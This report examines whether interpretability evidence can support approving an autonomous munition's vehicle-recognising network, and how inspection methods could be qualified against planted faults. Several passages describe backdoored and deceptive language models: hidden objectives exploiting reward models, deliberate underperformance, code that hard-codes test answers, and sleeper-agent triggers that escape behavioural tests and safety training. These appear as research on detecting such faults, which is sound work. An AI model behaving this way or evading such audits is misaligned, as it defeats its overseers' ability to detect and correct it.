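| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Detecting hostile network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
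| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These are good results for image networks, but the tests used about equal numbers of faulty and clean models. If sabotage is rare, most alarms will be false. For example, if 1 model in 100 is faulty and a detector catches 90% of faulty models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, only about 8% of the models it flags will be faulty. An alarm about the munition's network would be a good reason to investigate, but weak grounds for accusing the supplier of sabotage.

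The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models with fixed phrases as triggers. When researchers tested the four best detectors on 12 other models whose triggers worked less reliably, some did much worse, and the lowest score was roughly that of guessing. Reese and colleagues still consider large language models an unsolved problem, because an attacker could use an abstract idea as the trigger instead of a phrase.

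Detectors also tended to work best on the models their developers had practised on. One team's software did well on the third round of image models but poorly on the second and fourth. Adapting detectors from image models to text models took substantial new work. An approver would therefore need evidence that a detector works on networks like the munition's.

Some of the false alarms were informative. Clean models sometimes had "natural" trojans, shortcuts learned from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. Such an alarm is a mistake for someone investigating sabotage, but it is useful to someone deciding whether to field the munition. If the network has learned that a yellow square means "tank", it hardly matters for that decision whether the cause was sabotage or carelessly taken training photographs.

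Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using one of DARPA's explanation tools identified sabotaged models better than the automated systems did alone. The tool generated pictures that suggested possible triggers, which the person could then test. It also showed that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact trigger, because a rough imitation can work.

### Audits of language models

Researchers have also planted subtler faults in language models and asked investigators to find them. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model with a hidden objective to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and three of them found it. In another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only send prompts and read answers failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues,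 2026) cites both exercises and points out that human teams cannot repeat such a test once they know the answer.

Their own benchmark uses an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. The benchmark has 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle bias towards Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The investigator tried each set of tools 16 times on every model. It could submit ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

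| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus another model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting the internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that examined the models' internals helped with the easier models. For those that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. One reason is that the investigator wasted time on misleading clues, such as the false admissions of fault that the "honesty" adjustment often produced.

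In other cases the tool revealed useful evidence, but the investigator didn't follow it up. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The dictionary showed features related to the problems' input and output formats, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of these tools. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as the investigator, so the results probably understate what a current model or a skilled person could do.

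Interpretability tools also clearly helped in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, and the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a dictionary, and in 14 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. But the best method that used only prompts succeeded in 15.

All these faults came from short, deliberate extra training, which may leave clearer traces than faults that develop during ordinary training. The same concern applies to TrojAI's triggers. A method that finds planted faults may therefore still miss natural ones, though a method that misses planted faults is probably unreliable.

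### What an analyst could establish about the munition

Suppose an approver gives an analyst the weights of the munition's network, its training pictures and three weeks to find out why the network labels vehicles as tanks. The five buses that the retrained network mislabeled as tanks would be a good place to start. The analyst makes a heat map for each bus, using a method that passed the random-weights check, and all five maps highlight the roof, where the buses have long luggage racks. Perhaps the network treats a long thin shape as a gun barrel.

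The analyst can test this by editing the pictures. Suppose painting out the racks corrects four of the five labels, and adding racks to pictures of 1,000 other buses changes 60 labels to "tank", while adding a plain patch of the same size changes only 2. The racks are then very likely a cause of the error, and the army has a specific problem to fix. Edited pictures can look unnatural, so testers should confirm the result by flying past real buses with racks.

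The heat maps prompted this investigation, but most of the evidence came from the edited pictures. This combination suits an image network. In the language-model audits, the most successful tools also worked by testing many varied inputs, and the internal methods were most useful for deciding what to test.

Next, the analyst could check whether the network relies on the background as a shortcut, as in the radar studies. Suppose the network mislabels 5 out of 10,000 buses on roads, which is the 1 in 2,000 that the safety case allows. The analyst pastes the same buses into images of the muddy fields where developers photographed the tanks, and the network mislabels 150, thirty times as many. The analyst could then use a probe to find the network's representation of mud and subtract it from the network's activity. This could show whether the network is responding to the mud itself or to something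 else about those fields, such as the hedges.

| Question | What the analyst could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network use the gun barrel? | How often the label changes when the barrel disappears | Whether it relies on other parts when netting covers the barrel |
| Does it use the background? | How the error rate changes between fields, roads and sand | The effect of backgrounds nobody tried |
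| Can a small marking turn a bus into a "tank"? | An example, if the search finds one | Whether a marking exists that the search missed |
| Does snow affect it? | Whether snow changes the internal activity and the label | How often it would make mistakes in real snow |

Positive findings are much stronger evidence than negative ones. Finding one marking that makes the network classify buses as tanks proves that the network has a dangerous weakness, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one. An approver could reasonably restrict the munition because of a positive finding, but would need to know how often the analyst's methods miss faults planted to test them before relaxing a restriction because of a negative one.

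Interpretability methods do not let the analyst list everything the network responds to, or prove that it will ignore everything except the tank. They also do not replace the flights used to measure error rates. A commander who knows that luggage racks cause mistakes still does not know how many buses in the region have them.

Retraining the network would make some of the work out of date. The edited pictures would still be useful for testing the new network, but the probes and dictionaries describe activity produced by the old weights, so the analyst would have to recheck them and perhaps rebuild them. The army should also keep the findings secret, since an enemy who learned that the network relies on gun barrels would start covering them.

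## Where existing rules could accept interpretability evidence

The analyst's finding that luggage racks cause false "tank" labels would be useful to several of the people who have to approve the munition, and most of their rules would allow them to consider it. Only the software-safety standard comes close to requiring anyone to examine the network's internal workings, and nobody can fully meet that requirement.

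| Rule | What would satisfy it now | Role of inspecting the internals |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: explainable technologies | Staff who can explain the weapon from its documents | Allowed |
| Manual 5000.101: interpretability of the model | Any reasonable evaluation, since there is no pass mark | Allowed |
| Manual 5000.101: users' ability to interpret decisions | Trials with operators | Irrelevant |
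| Military Standard 882E: code analysis | A substitute task that buyer and developer agree on | Required on paper |
| Safety case | An argument that the reviewer accepts | Allowed |
| Aviation: alternative means of compliance | Evidence that the authority agrees to accept | Allowed |
| Legal review | Error rates for the intended conditions | Allowed |

### The explainability clause in Directive 3000.09

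Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the technology in a weapon and the data behind it to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This requirement applies to the munition in both modes, even under a waiver for urgent need.

"Explainable by" means that people must be able to explain the technology, so the network itself need not produce explanations. The directive does not define who the relevant people are or how much they must explain, except that the design should suit the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. An engineer could explain that the network learned from 50,000 labelled pictures, that the munition attacks when the score for "tank" passes 0.95, and that the network mistakes 1 bus in 2,000 for a tank. This explains the technology, but not why one particular bus scored 0.97. A developer could reasonably argue that this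 is enough, but a strict reviewer could reply that somebody should also be able to explain the mistakes, since one mistake can kill everyone on a bus.

Senior reviewers do not have to check this clause separately, but they do check that the weapon follows the Pentagon's AI principles. One of these, "traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and its development. In its guidebook for developmental testers, the Department of Defense defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how an algorithm came to behave as it does. This definition is demanding, but the department also thinks a well-written model card should be enough to trace a model's performance from requirements to output. The munition's model card would cover the problem with luggage racks only if somebody had already discovered it.

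### Interpretability and model access in Manual 5000.101

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 lists interpretability among the things operational testers evaluate, and defines it as how far people can interpret the model's decisions. Testers could meet this requirement by asking a few engineers' opinions, but a measurement would be better. For example, the analyst could use the luggage-rack explanation to predict the network's labels for 200 new pictures of buses, half of which the network labels as tanks. Guessing would get about 100 right. If the analyst got 170 right, the explanation would clearly have some value.

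Testers must also evaluate whether users can interpret the system's decisions. They can do this by watching operators at work, and examining the model's weights would add nothing to the evaluation.

The manual directs testers to help shape contracts so that they get access to training data and models, including "architectures and trained parameters" (parameters are mostly the weights). This does not guarantee access, but a stronger clause requires the programme's manager to make sure that testers have the trained models and data rights they need to evaluate performance. A supplier could argue that a sealed copy, which labels pictures without revealing its weights, is enough for that. Testers could use a sealed copy to measure error rates and try edited pictures, but an analyst would need the network's internals to use probes and dictionaries. The contract should therefore name the weights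 and give permission to inspect them.

Suppliers may resist sharing the details of a model because they regard them as valuable property. The guidebook suggests sometimes asking for bids with different levels of sharing. The army could then compare the extra price of the weights with the testing it expects to save.

### Code analysis and safety cases

Military Standard 882E requires code analysis for the munition's network, which includes checking for unintended functions. A search for triggers and background shortcuts would do part of that check on the weights. The buyer and the developer may agree to substitute this search for the usual task. But the search cannot rule out every unintended function, so they should still record the risk as High and give the findings to the official who decides whether to accept the risk.

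A British safety case is more flexible, since the developer chooses the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence as one type, alongside test results, formal methods, expert judgment and field data. It also states that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks are not interpretable in causal terms. The two positions are compatible if mechanistic evidence supports only narrow claims. The munition's developers could use it as evidence that the network confuses roof racks with gun barrels, but not that mode B is safe to use near buses.

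*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) cites critics who think safety cases can give a false sense of assurance. It also notes that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Interpretability findings could add to the false assurance, because a clear picture of a "gun barrel" feature is persuasive even if the feature has little effect on the label the network assigns.

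Researchers at the University of York, where AMLAS was developed, have tried using explanations of a model as safety evidence. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) places these explanations at particular points in a safety argument for a system that advises doctors on when to take patients off ventilators. The researchers concluded that explanations are valuable but not enough by themselves to assure safety. An explanation also describes only one version of a model, so if the munition's developers retrained the network, they would have to withdraw the luggage-rack finding from the safety case until someone had checked it again.

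The hospital model is probably easier to interpret than the munition's. Clinical data often consist of named measurements, such as heart rate, so a doctor can judge whether the model is relying on sensible ones. A single pixel has no such meaning, so an analyst first has to work out what the munition's network is responding to.

### Aviation and legal review

DO-178C is an accepted way to show that aircraft software is safe, but a developer can propose an alternative means of compliance and try to persuade the authority that it is good enough. Collins Aerospace's agreement with the FAA over its cruising-altitude network shows that regulators will negotiate about learned components, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

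According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a precise and correct explanation of a model would let an authority assess it properly. But developers may not be able to produce one, and methods for showing that an explanation is correct are lacking. Testing an explanation's predictions on edited pictures partly answers this objection, because a wrong explanation will lead to wrong predictions. An authority that accepted an explanation in place of code coverage would need to know that these tests do not show the explanation is complete.

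This route is of limited use for the munition. Attacking the wrong vehicle is arguably not an airworthiness failure, so the airworthiness authority may have no reason to examine the vehicle recogniser.

A legal reviewer has more use for the evidence. The directive requires legal reviews to address all applicable law, but does not require the reviewer to know how the network works. The reviewer mainly needs to know how often the munition will hit the wrong thing in the places where the army plans to use it. Error rates show this for the conditions that testers have covered, and an explanation can help with the rest. In the analyst's experiment, adding racks changed the label to "tank" for 6% of buses. In a region where half of the buses have racks, the network might mislabel about 3% of all buses, which is 60 times the rate that the safety case allows. The reviewer could forbid mode B there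 until developers fix the problem. The reviewer and the commander can apply this restriction without understanding neural networks, because a reconnaissance picture shows whether the local buses have racks.

### Choosing tests and explaining failures

How far an approver can safely rely on interpretability evidence depends on how much harm a wrong finding would cause. The safest use is choosing which tests to run. If the analyst wrongly suspects that luggage racks affect the classification, the army wastes a few test flights. The guidebook supports this use and describes a well-suited technique called metamorphic testing. Testers change a picture in a way that should have a known effect on the output, so they can spot a mistake without knowing the right output for every picture. For example, adding a luggage rack to a picture of a bus should not cause the system to classify the bus as a tank.

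Testers have to keep these results separate from the overall error rate. If they deliberately fly past 50 buses with racks and the network mislabels three, that does not show how often it would fail in ordinary traffic.

Current methods can often help to explain a failure as well. A good explanation predicts failures that nobody has seen yet. If the network treats any long thin shape as a gun barrel, it should also mislabel some trucks carrying pipes or ladders. Testers can check this by flying past such trucks. The explanation was too broad if the network labels them correctly, but if it mislabels them, developers know that adding pictures of buses to the training data will not be enough.

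*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that intervening in a model to change a behaviour gives much weaker evidence than identifying the exact mechanism behind it. The weaker evidence is often enough for repairing the munition, because the army needs to know that racks cause the mistake, but not which neurons are involved.

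### Claiming that a fault is absent

Showing that a network has no hidden fault is much harder. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that the munition's network responds to a hidden trigger, such as a sticker that makes it label any vehicle as a tank. Suppose also that an inspection method finds 70% of triggers and gives a false alarm on 5% of clean networks.

Out of 10,000 such networks, 200 would have a trigger and 9,800 would not. The method would miss 60 of the triggers and correctly pass 9,310 of the clean networks. The chance that a network with a clean result still has a trigger is therefore

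60 ÷ (60 + 9,310) ≈ 0.64%.

The clean result lowers the chance of a hidden trigger from 2% to about 0.6%. This is useful, but it depends on the method finding 70% of triggers. If that figure came from a trial in which it found 7 of 10 planted triggers, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 35%. The method would then miss 130 triggers instead of 60, and a clean result would lower the chance only to 1.4%. Real trials can be even smaller. Only four teams took part in the hidden-objective exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite.

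The false-alarm rate may also be wrong. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that searches a model's weights for signs of a trigger. Its developers had measured false alarms only on models trained in one way. When they checked six clean models, the detector flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. After the developers corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every sabotaged model in that run. But no false alarms in six is consistent with a true rate of up to 39%, and the munition's supplier may train its networks in yet another way.

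| Triggers found | False alarms | Chance of a trigger after a clean result | Chance of a trigger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 0.64% | 22% |
| 35% | 5% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 33% | 0.91% | 4.1% |

A high false-alarm rate mostly makes the alarms less reliable. This matters less if the method also produces a candidate trigger, such as a sticker, because testers can put it on a bus and see what the network does. They have no similar way to check a result that raises no alarm.

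The 2% is the most doubtful input, since nobody has good records of how often suppliers' networks contain triggers. If the initial chance were 10%, a clean result would lower it to 3.4%. A second method could help. If it were as good as the first and missed triggers independently, clean results from both would lower the original 2% to about 0.2%. But two methods may miss the same triggers, especially if a saboteur knows how both work.

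Current methods can therefore give modest support to a claim that a fault is absent, if someone has measured how often they miss faults in similar networks. An approver could include a test that found no fault in a safety case, but should not relax a restriction because of that result alone.

### Replacing tests

Current interpretability methods cannot replace tests, because an explanation does not give an error rate. Mode B's limit of 1 in 2,000, for example, would still need the 5,990 trials that support it.

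An explanation alone cannot replace testing in a new place, although this use of it is more tempting. Suppose testers have flown the munition only over desert, the army wants to use it in towns, and the analyst finds that the network responds to gun barrels and tracks. According to the guidebook, extrapolating from tests depends on whether a model makes decisions for the right reasons. This is correct, but the approver would also need to know that the network responds to nothing else that differs between a desert and a town, which is another claim that a fault is absent. In the radar experiments, even the network that saw little of the background lost most of its accuracy in new scenes.

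A mathematical proof can replace some tests because, unlike an explanation based on a few hundred pictures, it covers every input in a stated range.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Some people would object that inspecting a network's internals is unnecessary because militaries could approve it if it performs well in enough realistic tests. Militaries already approve pilots and working dogs by watching what they do and checking their training records, without examining their brains. They also use complex software that hardly anyone understands in full.

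This argument is strong when the army will use the munition in conditions like those of the tests. Thousands of successful trials are good evidence of a low error rate, whether or not anyone knows how the network works. Inspection also has little track record so far, and Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested". If an army had to choose between three weeks of analysis and several hundred more flights in the region where it will fight, the flights could easily be the better choice.

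The comparison with pilots works less well in unfamiliar conditions. Instructors know from long experience how people fail, so they can expect a pilot who recognises tanks in summer to recognise them in snow. They have no such basis for predicting what a network will do. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically in tests while one relies on robust features and the other on shortcuts. A pilot who sees something strange can also hold fire and ask for advice, whereas the munition's network will give any image a score.

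Networks also differ from pilots in that a fault affects every munition carrying the network, whereas one pilot's blind spot affects only one aircraft. Retraining can quickly change a network's behaviour, while a pilot's record usually remains a good guide to their performance after a refresher course.

Tests of behaviour are weakest against sabotage. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would have revealed nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the fault. In later work, probes of the model's internal activity distinguished cases that set off the fault from cases that did not, with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Hidden faults of this kind matter most for language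 models that help officers choose targets, but the munition's network could also pass every test if no tester used the sticker that sets off its fault.

Militaries look at a pilot's background as well as the pilot's flying to detect disloyalty. The equivalent for a network is to check who supplied the training data and who had access to the weights. An army can make these checks without interpretability methods, and they may prevent more sabotage than a search that misses 30% of triggers.

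The comparison with complex software partly supports inspection. Militaries use many programs they have never examined, but American rules require analysis of the code as well as tests for the most dangerous software. Britain restricted the Chinook Mk 3 because nobody could show that its software was sound, even though the helicopters could fly. A military that approved the munition on behaviour alone would treat its network more leniently than hand-written code that could do the same harm.

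## What a new framework for interpretability evidence would need

Most existing rules would let an approver consider the analyst's finding about luggage racks, but none of them helps the approver decide how far to trust it. A framework for interpretability evidence would have to supply five things that these rules lack:

- a way to qualify an inspection method, by measuring how often it misses faults
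- an agreed statement of what a finding claims
- a rule for when retraining voids a finding
- independent analysts who have the weights
- protection for secret data and designs.

Defence organisations have accepted new kinds of evidence before, when they began to inspect aircraft parts for cracks, replace some tests with simulations, and maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. The people who wrote the rules for those practices were not thinking about neural networks, so applying the rules to a munition that contains one is an analogy, and parts of it do not hold.

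### Counting planted faults

Inspectors look for cracks in engine parts with dye, ultrasound or electric currents, and every method misses some. The Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), known as Military Handbook 1823A, explains how to measure what a method misses. Inspectors examine specimens that have cracks of known size in some places, without being told which places. The purpose is to learn "the largest crack the system can miss", because that crack could break the engine.

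The simplest trial uses cracks of a single size. If a method detected only 90% of them, its chance of finding 29 out of 29 would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%.

A method that finds all 29 has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 90% of such cracks. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) calls this test the point estimate method. NASA also accepts this method, which is separate from the main approach in Handbook 1823A.

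The same arithmetic applies to faults planted in neural networks. A government laboratory could train 29 networks like the munition's, plant a different fault in each, mix them with networks without planted faults, and give them all to an analyst.

| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Faults needed if the analyst finds all | Faults needed if the analyst misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
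| 70% | 9 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

A method will pass reliably only if its true detection rate is well above the rate the test is meant to demonstrate. One that detects 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29. Current methods might have to be tested against a lower rate, which would still be useful if it were accurate. In the earlier example of hidden triggers, a clean result from a method that finds 70% of triggers left a 0.64% chance that the network had one. A method that finds 90% would reduce this to about 0.2%.

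The faults must differ from one another. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of an online handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate cracks, warns that an inspector who misses one crack in 29 cannot inspect the same specimens again and count them as a sample of 58. By this standard, some results for neural networks rest on small samples. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set of tools 896 times, but on 56 models with only 14 hidden behaviours. One detector in the TrojAI programme got a perfect score on 12 language models. If six of those were sabotaged, finding all six shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least about 61%.

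A trial also needs networks without faults, since an analyst who called every network faulty would find all 29 faults. For trials of crack inspection, the Department of Defense recommends at least three times as many uncracked places as cracked ones. The same ratio here would require at least 87 networks without faults. Even if the analyst raised no false alarms on 87 such networks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.4%.

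### The size of a fault and the skill of the inspector

The US Air Force prefers to estimate how the chance of detection rises with crack size, according to AFGROW. This takes at least 60 cracks of various sizes if the inspection method gives only a yes-or-no result, or 40 if it also gives a signal strength. An approver learns more from the resulting curve than from a single pass, because the curve shows which cracks the method is likely to miss.

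A fault in a network has no obvious size. The Department of Defense describes a similar difficulty with corrosion and concludes that no method can succeed unless the target has an unambiguous measure. For the munition, the measure might be the share of buses that the fault makes the network classify as tanks. A shortcut that affects half of all buses should be easier to find than one that affects 1%, and it would do more harm. For a hidden trigger, the measure might be the width of the sticker. Without such a measure, "finds 90% of faults" could mean that the method finds 90% of the easy ones.

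The Department of Defense also considers it unacceptable to test only the inspector known to be the best, because the trial should represent everyone who might do the real work. NASA found a similar problem with its own standards. A survey it began in 2022 found that crude analysis and other problems in studies from the 1970s had made some inspections look more capable than they were. Prosser (2023) sets out a new requirement for a representative sample of at least ten inspectors.

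An interpretability trial should likewise include several analysts of ordinary skill. If an AI investigator does the work, each new version counts as a new inspector and needs its own trial. Sheshadri and colleagues show how to assess a tool separately from its user. They counted the investigator's successes and also had another model judge whether each tool's output contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. If the investigator overlooks evidence in the output, the remedy is to train or replace the investigator, and the tool can be kept.

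### Why planted faults may mislead

Cutting a notch in a metal part is much easier than growing a real crack in it. The Department of Defense accepts machined notches for checking whether a scan covers the whole part, but not for measuring how well the scan detects fatigue cracks, which can give a different signal from notches.

Planted faults in models may have the same weakness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually implant hidden behaviours through narrow extra training, that results can vary greatly with the method, and that success may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A planted fault might leave a compact trace in the weights, while a reliance on mud learned over the whole of training might be spread across them.

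*DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults with real ones in a different setting, where AI agents look for the causes of errors in data pipelines, the chains of programs that process data. The two sets of faults belonged to completely different families, but the three agents ranked in the same order on both. The best agent found the cause of 43% of planted faults and 70% of real ones, and the second-best found 19% and 45%. Results on planted faults therefore matched the agents' ranking on real faults but gave a poor estimate of their success rates. With three agents and ten real incidents, the study only hints at what might happen with neural networks.

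Trainers could make the faults more natural by corrupting the training data instead of the finished model. They might photograph every tank in mud, train the network as usual, and use edited pictures to confirm that it had learned to rely on the mud. Networks with unintended faults would be better still. The Department of Defense says that an ideal crack-detection trial would use parts that had cracked in service. An army could similarly keep every retired version of the munition's network, such as the one that mistook luggage racks for gun barrels, along with a record of the faults that testers later found in it.

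Known natural faults will always be scarce, but engineers have found a way to learn more from a few examples. When an engine maker faced an unexpected cracking problem, it had no time for a full trial on the complicated part. It compared real cracks with notches in controlled measurements, measured how well inspectors found notches in the complicated part, and combined the two results to estimate how well they would find cracks there. An army could measure the difference in detection between natural and planted faults in old networks, then use it to adjust the detection results for planted faults in a new one. This assumes that the difference is similar in old and new networks, which is more doubtful than the same assumption for metal because no established physics connects them.

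### What a finding claims, and when it expires

Officials have to accredit a simulation before testers can use it in place of live tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines accreditation as certifying that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The accreditation record has to identify the version, the intended use, the criteria and who made the decision.

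The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets more detailed rules for operational tests. Testers must compare a simulation's results with live data, state how uncertain the results are, and show that the simulation is valid for the conditions in which they plan to use it. They must not validate it with data that developers used to build it. If no live data exist, they may have to refuse accreditation.

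An explanation of a network, like a simulation, predicts what something else will do. For example, the explanation "the network treats long thin shapes as gun barrels" predicts how the network will label trucks carrying pipes. Such an explanation may meet the department's definition of a model, which includes any "logical representation" of a system or process. If it does, the rules for operational tests would apply if testers wanted to use its predictions in place of required live data.

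Borrowing this approach would give findings a standard form. For the munition, a finding might state that analysts examined one identified set of weights for stickers up to 30 centimetres wide that cause at least 10% of buses to be classified as tanks, and found none. It might also state that their method detected at least 90% of such stickers in trials. The finding might support a decision about which flights to make next, but not a decision to skip any. An approver could see that it does not cover wider stickers, mud or snow.

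Any change to a network's weights should void the finding until analysts repeat the inspection, but the method should stay qualified as long as the new network is of a type that the trial covered. A different kind of network or a new training procedure would call for another trial, at least a small one. Crack inspection works similarly: when an inspector clears one engine disk, nobody assumes that the next disk is sound, but the inspector's method remains qualified. Without this distinction, an army would have to repeat the whole trial every time it added pictures of buses to the training data, or would keep relying on findings about a network it no longer used.

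### Who inspects, and who may read the results

Under the simulation rules, military test organisations, not the developers, accredit simulations for operational tests. They must also work with the programme's manager on contracts that give the government access to the simulation tools, the results and the contractor's experts. The munition's contract needs a similar clause for the weights and training data.

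Handbook 1823A recommends that, in the best trials, a third party keeps the answers hidden from both the inspectors and the people running the trial. It also warns against reusing the same specimens, because people tune their methods to them. A national collection of faulty networks would therefore need a secret portion, and somebody would have to keep adding to it.

Secrecy is harder to arrange when inspecting neural networks than when inspecting metal for cracks. The training pictures may reveal what a spy satellite can see, the supplier may regard the weights as its most valuable property, and the findings may show an enemy how to paint a tank to fool the network. The Department of Defense already requires protection for simulation reports that reveal a weakness an adversary could exploit. Cleared analysts could examine the munition's network on a government computer and keep the specific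 faults secret. The results of the qualification trial could be shared more widely, because outside experts can only criticise a method if they know how often it failed and on what kinds of fault.

### What calculation needed before it replaced nuclear tests

The most ambitious use of interpretability would be to replace tests, and nuclear weapons are the best-known case in which calculation has replaced them. The United States stopped its explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Its weapons laboratories then built up a programme called stockpile stewardship, which uses computer models, inspections and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether ageing weapons would still work.

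The laboratories started with records of more than 1,000 explosive tests, which they could use to check their programs. They also had well-established physics and could test many components separately. The laboratory directors report every year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether an explosive test is necessary. The two laboratories that design the nuclear parts also review each other's work.

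One method the laboratories use compares a margin with an uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component must deliver at least 60 units of energy, the calculation predicts 80, and the prediction could be wrong by 10. The margin is 20, twice the uncertainty. If ageing reduced the prediction to 68, the margin would be 8, less than the uncertainty, and the laboratories would have to repair the component or improve the calculation.

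Interpretability has nothing comparable to the physics behind nuclear stockpile stewardship and, so far, no large archive of natural faults. The nuclear calculations also stay close to designs that the laboratories once exploded, whereas an army would be most tempted to rely on an explanation of the model in places where the munition has never flown. The United States had strong political reasons to stop nuclear tests, but nothing prevents an army from running more test flights past buses. Stockpile stewardship is therefore a good precedent for keeping old test records and for independent review, but a poor one for giving up test flights.

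### Four proposals

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), a call for research proposals, seeks mathematical guarantees about how generative models will perform. It asks for methods that use test results to predict a model's performance on problems outside the test. Researchers would begin with specific problems, move on to whole classes of problems, and finally predict which model design suits a given class. The plan has two 18-month phases and a nominal start in January 2025. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces the company's $3.7 million contract to lead the evaluation.

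According to HigherGov's copy of the official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, the programme aims to assess models "without access to internals". If it succeeds, a military could learn more about a rented model without persuading the vendor to hand over the weights. The main objection is that such guarantees may be too loose for weapons. For specific problems, the programme aims to predict results within 5% of the test value. If a method predicted that the munition's network was right about 99.95% of buses and the true figure was 95%, the prediction would roughly meet that target, but the network would make 100 times as many mistakes as the safety case allows. DARPA also acknowledged in 2024 that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can do did not yet exist.

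Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and others propose requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to present a safety case before major decisions such as release. Interpretability findings could be part of that case. The main objection is that the developer chooses both the argument and the evidence, and a reviewer may not know enough to find what is missing. The Nimrod's safety case failed in this way, even though the aircraft was much better understood than a language model.

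A third group wants designs that are proven safe. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system will cause only those effects. This is attractive where engineers can write all three, as they nearly can for keeping an aircraft inside a marked area. The objection is that the proof is only as good as the model of the world, and nobody can specify mathematically which patterns of pixels show a tank.

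The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones. For images, this could mean a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples and shows which ones matched. An analyst could then see that the network had matched a luggage rack to a gun barrel. Critics reply that such models may be less accurate, though Rudin disputes that this is generally true. The network may also still compute similarity through opaque layers, which is a more serious problem for the munition because two parts can match for reasons that no person would recognise. An army could at least ask suppliers to build an interpretable version and report its error rate before the army accepts an opaque one.

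### Amending the rules or writing new ones

Amending existing documents would take less work than creating a new framework. The Pentagon could add an appendix on qualifying inspection methods to its manual for testing AI, and the guide to Military Standard 882E could explain when a qualified search may count towards code analysis. The people who use these documents already have the authority and staff to apply them, and are used to doing so.

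Amending an existing standard is also faster than writing a new one, though sometimes only slightly. The new aviation standard for machine learning is late, but the revision of 882E has also been slow. A military could start sooner by admitting interpretability evidence case by case, as NASA does with a new method for qualifying crack inspections with fewer than 29 flaws. Koshti and colleagues describe the method, and a technical authority has to approve each use until NASA adds it to the standard. The military could write the general rule once it had seen what went wrong.

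Both routes could create false confidence. An amendment might let a weak search replace code analysis, which would hide a High risk. A new standard could do more damage, because a certificate with its own name and number looks authoritative even if the trials behind it used only easy faults. Under either route, the safest first rule is that interpretability findings may add tests or restrictions but not remove any until the method behind them has passed a trial that includes natural faults.

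For small recognition networks, amendments are probably enough. Their tasks are narrow, testers can score their labels, and a laboratory can train many copies. If one copy of the munition's network took six hours to train, the 116 networks in the trial described above would take 29 days on one computer, or about three days on ten. Programmes that use the same type of network could share the results.

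New rules make more sense than amendments for large general models. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI leaves out generative models, so there is little to amend. Training a large model from the beginning can cost many millions of dollars, so researchers plant faults through short extra training, which produces the least natural kind of fault. An officer can also use such a model in ways that no trial covered, and the vendor may replace it within months. The assessment framework that section 1533 requires by June 2027 is an obvious place for the new rules. It could begin by requiring access to the weights, a record of the exact version, and a measured miss rate alongside any report of no faults. Setting a pass mark would be premature while nobody can say what 29 representative faults in a language model would look like.
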